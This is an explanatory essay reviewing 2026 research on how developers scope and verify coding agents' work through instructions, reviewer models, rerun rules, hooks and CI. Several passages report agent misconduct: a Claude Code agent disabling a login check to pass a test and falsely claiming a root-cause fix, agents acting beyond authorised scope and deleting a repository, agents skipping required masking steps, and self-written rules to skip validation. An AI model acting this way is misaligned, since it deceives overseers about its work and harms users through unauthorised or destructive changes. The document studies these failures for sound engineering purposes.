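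A developer can also name the wrong check. Suppose the bug report about the missing page had said that the agent only needed to run the tests for `total_pages`. Agent B could still have read the code that calls the function and found the export routine. But calculating the export's page count for 100 and 101 items would have gone beyond the requested check, even though that calculation confirmed that the blank page was gone. A developer who doesn't know what else depends on the code could instead ask the agent to test the function and every caller it finds. This still limits the checking, but the limit depends on which callers the agent finds.

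### Checks that an agent leaves out

ParanoiaEval treats a targeted test of the change as ordinary work, along with reading the relevant code, rerunning a test after a failure and a fix, checking the style of the changed files and looking over the final diff. Even a full test run is usually acceptable unless the fact or the task's list of acceptable work rules it out. An agent therefore commits no violation by running one suitable test after its edit. The study supports telling agents when they can stop verifying, but gives developers no reason to have them skip verification.

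But an agent that skips the test commits no violation either. Agent A, which edited one line of the pagination code and ran nothing, would score perfectly on restraint. On most tasks that involve an edit, it would also count as successful if the edit happened to be right. This makes Sonnet 4.6's low violation rate hard to interpret. The model may judge well which precautions matter, or it may check less, even when it should check more.

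The requests also don't include vague directives such as "no busywork" or "keep it minimal". Luo and colleagues deliberately wrote them without prohibitions, and each fact concerns one identifiable precaution. An agent told "no busywork" has to decide which steps that covers, and the good results from stating how much to check can't show whether it would count the targeted test as busywork. The follow-up can't show this either, because its requests either name the check or leave the amount of checking unspecified.

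In the follow-up, Luo and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of possible next steps, one excessive and one proportionate. When every pair favored doing less, the model began to skip required work. On one set of tasks, it submitted without running the requested test in 11.9% of runs, and on tasks like those it had trained on, its completion rate fell from 99% to 70%. This gives some reason for concern about vague directives, although they may not have the same effect, since training changes a model more deeply than a sentence in a prompt does. Adding pairs in which submitting too early was the wrong choice eliminated the early submissions and brought completion back to 99%.

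## Instructions to test more and instructions to test less

Developers who worry about skipped tests may tell an agent to "always run the tests", while those paying for long sessions may tell it not to run them twice. Researchers tried both kinds of directive in 2026. Telling agents to test more had mixed effects. A set of rules that included a limit on repeated tests saved money in most settings, with little or no drop in the number of tasks solved.

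### Test-driven development with a small model

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a failing test, changes the code until the test passes, and then tidies up. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave instructions for this procedure to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, and counted the regressions in its patches for the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used a compressed version that runs on consumer hardware. In a third condition, the agent also received a map, a text file listing the tests related to each source file. It was supposed to look up the files it had changed, run those tests and fix any failures.

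| Instructions | Patches submitted | Tasks resolved | Previously passing tests that failed | Patches that broke at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about testing | 86 | 31 | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 26 |
| TDD procedure | 75 | 31 | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 25 |
| TDD procedure and test map | 74 | 29 | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 25 |

The last column hardly changes, so the agent broke something about equally often under all three sets of instructions. The percentages are worst with the TDD procedure and best with the map because a few patches broke every test. Under the TDD procedure, four tasks on which every test failed account for 683 of the 799 failures. Without it, two such tasks account for 402 of the 562. Leaving these tasks out, the rates are 1.6% with the TDD procedure and 1.8% without it, compared with 1.8% for the map. Those patches matter, since a change that breaks 352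 tests is a serious failure, but a comparison that depends on so few tasks could easily come out differently on another hundred tasks.

The agent with the map also submitted no patch for any of those four tasks, so it could not have broken anything in them. Alonso and colleagues suggest that it withheld patches when the map showed a risk, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because the agent with only the TDD procedure left almost as many tasks without a patch (25, against 26 with the map).

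They ran no significance tests. The sample may also be narrower than it looks, because astropy and Django come first alphabetically among the benchmark's 12 projects and have 253 tasks between them.

Alonso and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra failures. The long instructions took up context that a small model needed for the code, and the agent attempted more ambitious fixes without knowing which tests they might break. They caution that frontier models may behave differently. Their follow-up used another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 25 tasks. With the map and only 20 lines of instructions, the model resolved eight tasks instead of six. It broke no tests in either condition, so the follow-up can't confirm the effect on regressions.

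The results also don't show how often the agent wrote a test first. Agents asked to use a named technique often adopt its form but otherwise test much as they would have anyway. For the pagination bug, an agent could obey "write a test first" by checking that 100 items at 20 to a page give 5 pages. The broken function passes that test because the last page is full. A useful instruction would require the agent to see the test fail before the fix, which Goel and colleagues found agents seldom do. A test map could also help by directing the agent to the export's tests, if the project had any.

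### One instruction in two positions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested a much shorter instruction on seven more capable models. It told the agent to run the changed code as a user or test would, read the real output, and fix anything wrong, rather than just reread its work. On SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points when the instruction was added to the system prompt and fell by 1.1 points when the same text was added to the end of the user's request.

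The table shows the change for each model and the change from one version of a stronger intervention, in which a second model reviews the patch.

| Model | Instruction in system prompt | Instruction in user's message | Review by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | −2.3 | −2.3 | +4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | +6.9 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +2.3 | −3.4 | +6.9 |
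| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +4.6 | −5.7 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | +2.3 | −2.3 | +17.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +12.6 | +8.0 | +13.8 |
| Average | +3.9 | −1.1 | +6.6 |

MiniMax-M2.5, released in February 2026, gained far more from the instruction than any other model. Without it, the averages would be +2.5 and −2.7.

These numbers are also imprecise. The published changes are all multiples of about 1.15 points, which implies 87 runs per model and condition, or 29 tasks attempted three times each. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 7 points for a single model's change and about 2.6 points for the average over seven models. Using the same tasks in both conditions probably makes the errors somewhat smaller. The gain of 3.9 points is plausible but uncertain, and the loss of 1.1 points is indistinguishable from no effect. On Terminal-Bench, the average gains were small in both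 positions (3.3 points in the system prompt and 1.2 in the user's message).

Zhang and colleagues recommend putting a short instruction in the system prompt and leaving the user's message for the task. Some of the forum users who wrote limits on edits found instead that a limit worked better in the message than in a standing file. Zhang and colleagues' experiment didn't test instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, where many developers would put such an instruction.

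The instruction barely changed how much the agents did. On SWE-bench Verified, they took about as many steps and wrote about as much text as they did without it. If the instruction helped, it probably did so by changing what the agents checked. In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 normally looked at its output files and row counts but missed the requirement that the links in a network point in a certain direction. With the instruction, it went back to this requirement and corrected the file.

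Extra checking can also break working code. When instructed to check more, Qwen3.7-Max set up a server that deploys code from several branches, then deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that triggers deployment, and the model failed a task it had passed without the instruction. A developer who asks for more tests on a live system may therefore want to say where the agent can run them.

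None of the seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the experiment doesn't test Anthropic's advice to delete such instructions for Claude Opus 5.

### Reminders, rejected completions and a second model

A harness can intervene while the agent works instead of relying on one instruction at the start. Zhang and colleagues found that in ordinary Terminal-Bench runs, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their file-editing steps with a recognisable check before editing again or finishing. Skipping a check can be reasonable, since a change may take several edits before it can run, but reminders could still prompt more checks.

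A reminder after each edit, up to four times, raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 3.6 points when sent as a system message, but made no real difference (−0.3 points) when sent as a user message. Runs with reminders cost 11% to 15% less, perhaps because agents found mistakes before building on them. On Terminal-Bench, agents ran a recognisable check within two steps of 58% to 72% of the user-message reminders, depending on the model. Some of those checks didn't test the relevant requirement. In a task about fixing overfull lines in a document, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that the document compiled but overlooked that it had substituted words the task didn't allow.

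The harness can also send the agent a message when it tries to finish. Messages asking it to run and check its work changed the average on SWE-bench Verified by −0.5 or +1.5 points, depending on the type of message. A message claiming that an automated verification pass had found the task incomplete raised the average by 4.1 to 6.2 points. No such pass had taken place, and the harness sent the message whether or not anything was wrong. Total costs rose by about half.

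That message is a poor choice for anyone who wants small diffs. On Terminal-Bench, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs when the user sent it, compared with 38% to 66% after a request to look over their changes. As FixedBench showed, agents readily edit code that needs no change.

Zhang and colleagues favour a separate reviewer. When the agent finishes, a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, starts afresh with the task and the diff. It runs its own checks, may not alter the code, and sends any problems back for the agent to fix. They tested four versions, two of which also gave the reviewer the agent's log. On SWE-bench Verified, the four versions gained 3.9 to 6.6 points on average and raised costs by at most 4%. On Terminal-Bench, they gained 5.9 to 9.5 points and raised costs by 13% to 25%.

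Results on Terminal-Bench are fairly consistent, with a loss in only one of 28 comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified, much of the gain comes from Kimi-K2.7-Code, and without that model the four average gains range from 1.9 to 4.8 points. The weakest version did no better there than the instruction in the system prompt, which cost nothing extra. A reviewer is therefore a reasonable choice for difficult work, but these results don't show that every bug fix needs one.

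The reviewer helps because it doesn't share the agent's assumptions. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates on lines that also contain a network address. It tested the pattern and declared the work finished. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed, and the agent corrected the pattern.

The reviewer's instructions also say that it must judge only the requirements of the task and must not tell the agent to rewrite working code. Such limits might have helped in the case from *Adversarial Review*, where the main agent turned a reviewer's question into an unrequested function. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether their patches grew.

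### Rules against repeating a test

Some testing is wasteful. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, agents reran the same tests without having changed the patch. In one Django task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried eight times to run the same test with a command that couldn't find it, before discovering that Django has its own test runner. In another, an agent couldn't decide whether it was allowed to update an outdated test. It ran one test suite 22 times and a single test 18 times without making another edit, until it ran out of steps.

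Hu and colleagues wrote seven rules against this and two other kinds of waste, rereading code and rewriting similar scripts. Three of the rules concern tests:

- Find out how the project runs its tests before trying to run them.
- Save the full output of a test run and search that file instead of running the test again. Rerun the test only if the source code has changed.
- Stop when repeated steps produce no new evidence. If the obstacle is something like a broken test setup, submit the best available patch even if it isn't fully verified.

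They then tested the rules on 200 other SWE-bench Verified tasks and 100 from SWE-bench Pro. The table includes Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source harness.

| Harness and model | Benchmark | Cost | Repeated tests | Tasks solved, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | −14% | −5% | −1.5 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | −42% | −39% | +0.5 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | Verified | −16% | −30% | −2.2 |
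| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3.5 Plus | Verified | −11% | −7% | +2.7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Pro | −2% | +46% | −2.3 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Pro | −33% | −23% | 0.0 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | Pro | −8% | −5% | +2.0 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3.5 Plus | Pro | +4% | +4% | +1.0 |

Costs fell by more than the usual variation between runs in six of the eight settings. The changes in tasks solved averaged almost exactly zero, and only Claude Code's loss of 1.5 points, or three tasks in 200, exceeded the usual variation. Claude Code did slightly worse on both benchmarks and saved less than Mini-SWE-Agent with the same model. Its built-in prompt and tools already prevent some of this waste, so the rules had less to remove.

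The rule about reruns can't explain most of the savings. Repeated tests accounted for at most 5.4% of a task's cost, and for less than 1% in Claude Code. Avoiding a step saves more than the cost of running it, because the model doesn't have to process its output again at every later step. But rereading code and rewriting scripts usually cost more than repeated tests even before that extra saving is counted. Hu and colleagues tested all seven rules together, so the effect of the rerun rule alone is unknown. None of the models they used is among the newest.

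The rerun rule is nevertheless a good example of a limit on effort that an agent can apply without much judgment. "Busywork" requires it to guess whether a test will be useful, whereas it can easily check whether the code has changed. Suppose Agent B, which repaired both the page count and the export, runs a test that expects 6 pages in the export for 101 items:

| When the test runs | What is new since the last run | Does it provide new evidence? |
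|---|---|---|
| After a first command that couldn't find the test | The command | Yes, the first real result |
| After the repair of `total_pages` | The code | Yes, the export now has 7 pages |
| Again, to show only the last lines of output | Nothing | No, if the agent saved the output |
| After the removal of the export's extra 1 | The code | Yes, the export has 6 pages again |

The first row shows why the rerun rule needs the rule about finding the right command. Taken literally, "rerun only if the source code has changed" would forbid running a corrected command after the first one failed. It would also forbid rerunning a test that passes or fails at random, though rerunning it is sometimes the only way to discover that its results are random.

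The permission to submit an unverified patch is riskier. Hu and colleagues justify it by pointing out that a correct patch is better than none, but an agent that couldn't run the tests doesn't know whether its patch is correct. A wrong patch scores no worse than a missing one in a benchmark, but in a real project someone may merge it. Zhang and colleagues handle the same situation better, with reminders that the agent should say "unverified" when it can't run a check.

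Hu and colleagues also had each model write its own rules from its earlier runs. These rules saved less, and the reductions exceeded the usual variation in only three of eight settings. Some also went further than banning repeats. Qwen3.5 Plus wrote a rule to skip renewed validation if, among other conditions, "static verification suffices", meaning that reading the code is enough. Agent A could have cited that rule. The number of solved tasks didn't fall, but these benchmarks wouldn't detect a regression that no test covers.

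### Making checks cheaper

A developer can also reduce the cost of checking without limiting how much the agent checks. *EnvOpt* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) had one agent improve the files and tools that another agent works with, without changing the second agent's harness. The first agent could, for example, add an index or convert documents into a format that is easier to search. Across five benchmarks, only two of which involve fixing bugs, this lowered costs by 48% on average, with similar or higher success rates. The savings carried over to stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, but those results come from office and data tasks.

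One of the two bug-fixing benchmarks uses tenacity, a Python library for retrying failed operations. For this library, the first agent wrote a script that reads the latest code change, finds the relevant test files, runs them and reports the result. Like the map in *TDAD*, the script identifies the relevant tests, but it also runs them, so the agent doesn't have to work out a command. The agent solved 8.9% more tasks in fewer steps with all the changes to its environment than with a competing method, which had matched the unassisted agent. Because the comparison covers all the changes together, it doesn't isolate the script's contribution.

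Automated checks can also be wrong. For Bleve, a search library written in Go, the first agent added a check to a test script that rejected any fix containing a particular piece of code. The check saved time on the tasks at hand but rejected some correct fixes in the next set, and the second agent spent much longer getting around it. Li and colleagues discarded the change. In the data benchmark, a tool for splitting database commands failed whenever a semicolon appeared inside quoted text. The bug remained through four rounds of improvement, during which the second agent assumed its own commands were at fault and spent extra effort rewriting them.

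## Giving the reason along with the limit

A rule such as "rerun a test only if the code has changed" works because someone foresaw that waste, but no list of rules can cover every step an agent might take or skip. A developer can also state the reason for a limit and let the agent work out which steps it affects. Anthropic recommends this, and the argument for it is good, but nobody appears to have tested it on a scope-limiting directive.

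### What a reason adds to a limit

Suppose a developer writes "keep it minimal, because a reviewer has to read every changed line". The agent can tell from the reason how the limit applies to actions the developer didn't mention. Running tests and searching for callers add nothing for the reviewer to read, so the agent has no reason to cut back on them. Reformatting a file adds a lot, so the agent should avoid it.

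With a different reason, the same three words ask for something else:

| Reason for "keep it minimal" | Smaller diff? | Fewer test runs? | Shorter report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer has to read every changed line | Yes | No | No |
| A colleague is rewriting the same file | Yes, in that file | No | No |
| The test servers charge by the minute | No | Yes | No |
| The developer will read the report on a phone | No | No | Yes |

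A reason can explain why extra lines are a burden without showing the agent which ones are worth adding. A regression test adds lines to read, so the first reason counts against it, although many reviewers would want one. The second line of Agent B's pagination repair is also one more line to read. The developer therefore still has to specify the checks that the task requires.

Reasons also help whoever maintains the rules. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools never changed after the first commit. Without a stated reason, a team can't tell when a rule like "keep changes minimal" is no longer needed. If the file explains that the limit exists because one person reviews everything, the team knows to delete it when that person gets help.

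### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering best practices*, from November 2025, recommends explaining why a constraint exists and calls this particularly effective with newer models. In its example, "NEVER use bullet points" becomes a request for paragraphs, because the user finds flowing prose easier to read. Anthropic gives no measurements. The new version also tells the model what to write instead of what to avoid, which the guide recommends separately, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason.

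OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, supports the idea less directly. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI says models should understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't address a situation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns of two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions too literally fails in cases the user didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. On this view, a directive is evidence of what the developer wants, and stating the reason for it adds evidence, so the agent has less to decide privately.

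But understanding the purpose doesn't entitle the agent to cross the limit. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a model booking a business trip with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must never exceed either, even to serve the user's interests. Under the same rule, an agent told to "change only `total_pages`" would have to leave the export alone and report the blank page. If the developer wants the agent to repair callers too, the limit has to allow it.

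According to thezvi, the revision also lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects. "Keep it minimal" is hardly an explicit override, so an agent that followed the Spec should still warn that fixing a typo could replace a load balancer. "Reply with the diff and nothing else" might well suppress that warning. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so today's agents may not behave this way.

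### Longer files and convenient excuses

Giving reasons makes prompts longer. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that Claude ignores instructions in an overlong CLAUDE.md, and advises developers to cut any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found a median of 818 words of instructions per project, and a tenth of projects had more than about 3,000. At 15 words each, one reason would add less than 2% to the median, but thirty would add more than half.

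Developers can save reasons for rules that need interpretation. "Run `pytest` before you finish" doesn't need one, but "no busywork" does.

An agent can also stretch a reason. It might argue that skipping a test is kinder to a busy reviewer, because a failure would lead to more edits to read. Agents do produce plausible accounts of bad decisions, even if this one sounds far-fetched. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to make a failing admin page test pass. The test failed because the login check rejected everyone. The agent rewrote the check to let everyone in, left a comment where the authentication should go, and reported that it had fixed the root cause.

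In that case, the user had given a goal but no boundary. A directive that states only its purpose could have the same weakness. Adding what the purpose doesn't excuse, such as skipping tests, leaves less room for such arguments.

Some instructions may fail however well a developer explains them. In one task in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models had to find and mask personal data before analysing it, and they skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. In another task, they kept the required audit trail in 97% of sessions. The study suggests that training rewards detailed answers but not carrying out steps in order. If so, an explanation would have to overcome a trained habit. The study didn't test whether explaining the masking step would have helped.

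### One sentence about conflicting sources

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* reports the largest effect of a single sentence. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol added features to 40 small Python projects. In each project, the instruction file specified one convention, such as printing messages, while the code used another, such as a logging library. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and matched the existing code in 4.2%.

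The researchers then added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code conflicted, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose by 87.2 percentage points, to 91.4%.

The sentence also stopped a serious form of over-editing. Without it, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code.

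Even without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but it mostly followed the file anyway. The researchers' explanation is that the model receives instruction files as instructions but code as tool output, which models learn to give less authority. This may also help explain why agents in ParanoiaEval responded so little to safeguards described in the repository. Developers who want an agent to take a reason into account should probably write it next to the limit rather than in a contributors' guide.

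However, the sentence tells the agent which source to follow without giving the reason, which is that instruction files go out of date. The experiment shows how well a specific rule can settle a specific conflict. A third condition that added "because the documentation is often out of date" would have shown whether the reason made a difference.

### Removing a statement of scope

Qu and colleagues studied actions that go beyond what a user authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. The agent may delete the rubbish but not the passwords. They wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a block headed "Scope of consent". They ran three models in Claude Code and recorded how often each acted out of scope.

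| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, therefore comes from Claude Code running another company's model. With Anthropic's model, the rise was 11.9 points.

Qu and colleagues conclude that when a prompt spells out the scope, the agent stops inferring boundaries and matches its actions against the text. If so, an agent might also respond to the words of a reason without grasping its purpose. But an agent that understood the scope and obeyed it would have produced the same results. A test to distinguish the two explanations would need a danger that the text doesn't mention but its purpose clearly covers, such as a second password file under a different name.

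The effect is also less stable than the table suggests. When the researchers reran MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied four other features, GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of cases without a statement and 11.8% with an explicit one. That difference could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues chose the original set of 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result from it as an upper bound.

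A statement of scope, like the stated bounds on checking, specifies what the agent may do without explaining why. Removing it therefore can't show what happens when a developer keeps a limit and drops only the explanation.

### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment appears to compare how coding agents respond to the same scope-limiting directive with and without its reason. The developer whose agent read only the first few lines of a rules file later added the purpose to that instruction, but didn't measure the effect.

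A useful experiment would need more than two versions, because a longer prompt might change an agent's behaviour whatever the extra words were. The versions could be:

| Version | What follows "Keep it minimal" |
|---|---|
| Limit alone | Nothing |
| Reason about review | "because a reviewer has to read every changed line" |
| Reason about cost | "because the test servers charge by the minute" |
| Irrelevant addition | "and note that this project began in 2019" |
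| Explicit scope | "in the diff, but read and test as much as you need" |

The design depends on comparing the two reasons. If agents infer what a limit is for, the reason about review should shrink the diff without affecting testing, while the reason about cost should reduce test runs without affecting the diff. If both reasons have the same effect, the agent is probably responding to the general suggestion to do less.

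The version with explicit scope tests whether a reason is worth including. Plain wording may work just as well on the steps it names. A reason should help more on steps that no version mentions, so some tasks would need to include them, such as a tempting rename or a configuration file that the fix doesn't require. Other tasks should hide a dependency like the export routine. The researchers would count changed lines in code and in tests separately, run hidden tests on the callers, and record whether the agent ran any check that could have exposed a mistake.

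Testing the effect of adding a reason takes many runs. Suppose agents run a suitable check 90% of the time when given the limit alone. An experiment needs about 200 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 680 to detect a fall to 85%. Repeated runs of one task aren't fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

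### Two published rules

*Minimal but Complete* is a rare example of a published limit that comes with its reason. Its instruction to agents is to keep each change minimal but complete "because a change that is too large hides risk", while one that is too small can leave reviewers with "an unexplained half-step". Agent A's repair is a good example of such a half-step.

Only the explanation for human readers mentions tests and documentation. An agent that receives just the instruction has to guess what "complete" covers, and might decide that a one-line fix is complete once the line looks right.

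Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a prompt for coding agents that, by contrast, gives few reasons but spells out the procedure. The agent must make only edits that "directly solve the task", then build the program and run the relevant tests. Before editing, it must read every core file in full and look at at least one call to a function it needs to understand. If it skips a step, it must tell the user why.

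| | *Minimal but Complete* | Chromium's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the limit | Stated | Not stated |
| Limit on edits | As small as possible while complete | Only what directly solves the task |
| Required checks | Not listed in the instruction | Callers, build and relevant tests |
| Reporting | Not mentioned | An explanation for each skipped step |

Chromium's version gives Agent A much less latitude, because the agent can't simply edit a line and stop. But if it checked only one caller, and that was the on-screen list, it could still miss the export. Even an agent that found the export might decide that fixing its extra 1 isn't part of "directly" solving the reported problem. Chromium's procedure would help the agent find the export, and the reason in *Minimal but Complete* would help it decide what to do about the extra 1. Neither project has published a test of its wording.

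The rule about skipped steps is worth copying because it exposes the omission to the user, but it also gives the agent an approved way to skip a step by writing a single sentence. Chromium's example of a change that needs no tests, a trivial edit to a comment, at least indicates how good the reason for skipping should be.

Rules that protect tests directly seem uncommon. Among the projects in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* that have rules about writing tests, 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass, and 8.1% forbid trivial tests. These figures are rough because a language model assigned the labels and nobody corrected them.

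### Rewriting "keep it minimal, no busywork"

For the pagination bug, the developer could replace the original directive with four parts. The following text is an illustration, and nobody has tested it:

```text
Purpose: A reviewer has to read every changed line, so keep the diff
small. Reading code and running tests don't add to it.

Limit on edits: Change only what the page count and its callers need
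to work correctly. Don't rename, reformat or restructure anything.

The agent must find every caller of `total_pages`, check how many pages each one produces for 100 and 101 items at 20 to a page, and add one test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards.

Report: List the callers, the commands you ran and their results. Name
any check you couldn't run. Describe other problems you notice instead
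of fixing them.
```

Agent A could no longer treat the search for callers as busywork, because the directive requires it. The limit rules out Agent C's new class and configuration option. Agent B's second line is allowed because the export calls `total_pages`, so B doesn't have to decide whether the purpose justifies crossing the limit. If B notices that the function crashes when `size` is 0, it should report the crash but not fix it unless a caller can pass a 0.

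Asking for a report at the end keeps the developer informed and may also make the agent more likely to follow the instructions. In *The Compliance Gap*, requiring models to report as they worked raised compliance with process instructions from 0% to between 52% and 100% for five of six models. A final report might have a weaker effect, and agents can report things they haven't done. Anthropic recommends asking for evidence, such as the command and its output, which a reviewer can inspect without repeating the check.

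The rewrite also has weaknesses. An agent that may add only one test will probably test `total_pages`, which leaves the export unprotected against later changes. The developer also has to know the function's name, and may not if they have only noticed a missing page. The rewrite is also just over 100 words long, compared with five for the original, which would be far too long for a spelling correction.

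A shorter version for an instruction file might read, "Keep the diff small, because a reviewer reads every changed line. Reading code and running tests don't count against this." It keeps the reason and makes clear that the limit applies to edits rather than effort, but the developer would still have to name any particular check in the request.

### Checks outside the prompt

An agent may fail to follow an instruction, however it is worded. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm compliance, so a missed rule may go unnoticed without other tools. *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes two causes. The agent may overlook a rule, or it may put nearby code patterns or quick completion ahead of it. Giving a reason could help in the second case by showing why the rule matters, but it can't help an agent that has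 overlooked the whole line.

*ContextCov* proposes turning the rules in instruction files into programs that check the agent's work and give it immediate feedback. These programs also need to be checked, since some in Voria and colleagues' study were faulty.

Hooks offer a simpler way to enforce a few important rules. Anthropic describes instructions in CLAUDE.md as advisory, whereas a hook runs every time. One hook might run a style checker after each edit, and another might block changes to a particular folder. A Stop hook runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back to work until the tests pass, but Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight consecutive blocks.

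The project's CI can then block a change whose tests fail. It runs outside the agent's session, so it works regardless of what the agent understood. The settings must be correct, though, as Meiklejohn found when his agent merged changes in the few seconds before the required checks registered.

For the four-part directive, scripts could enforce some things and not others:

| Part | What a script can check | What it can't judge |
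|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nothing directly | Whether the change is easy to review |
| Limit on edits | Which files changed, and by how many lines | Whether a line was necessary |
| Required check | Whether the chosen tests ran and passed | Whether those tests cover the export |
| Report | Whether the report lists commands | Whether it leaves out an important problem |

A strict script can make things worse. A hook that blocks edits outside the pagination file would stop Agent B from repairing the export. A cap on changed lines would catch Agent C's rewrite but might also reject a good regression test. If the hook checks only that tests pass, the agent can satisfy it by weakening a test or disabling a login check. A script can detect that a test file changed, but someone has to decide whether the old test was wrong.

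A second model can make some of those judgments, but it needs a limit too. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that acting on all of them leads to extra abstraction, defensive code and tests for impossible cases. It recommends that the reviewer flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. The blank page in the export is such a problem if the developer has written "keep every caller of `total_pages` working", but if the only requirement is "keep it minimal", the reviewer, like the agent, has to guess what the developer meant.
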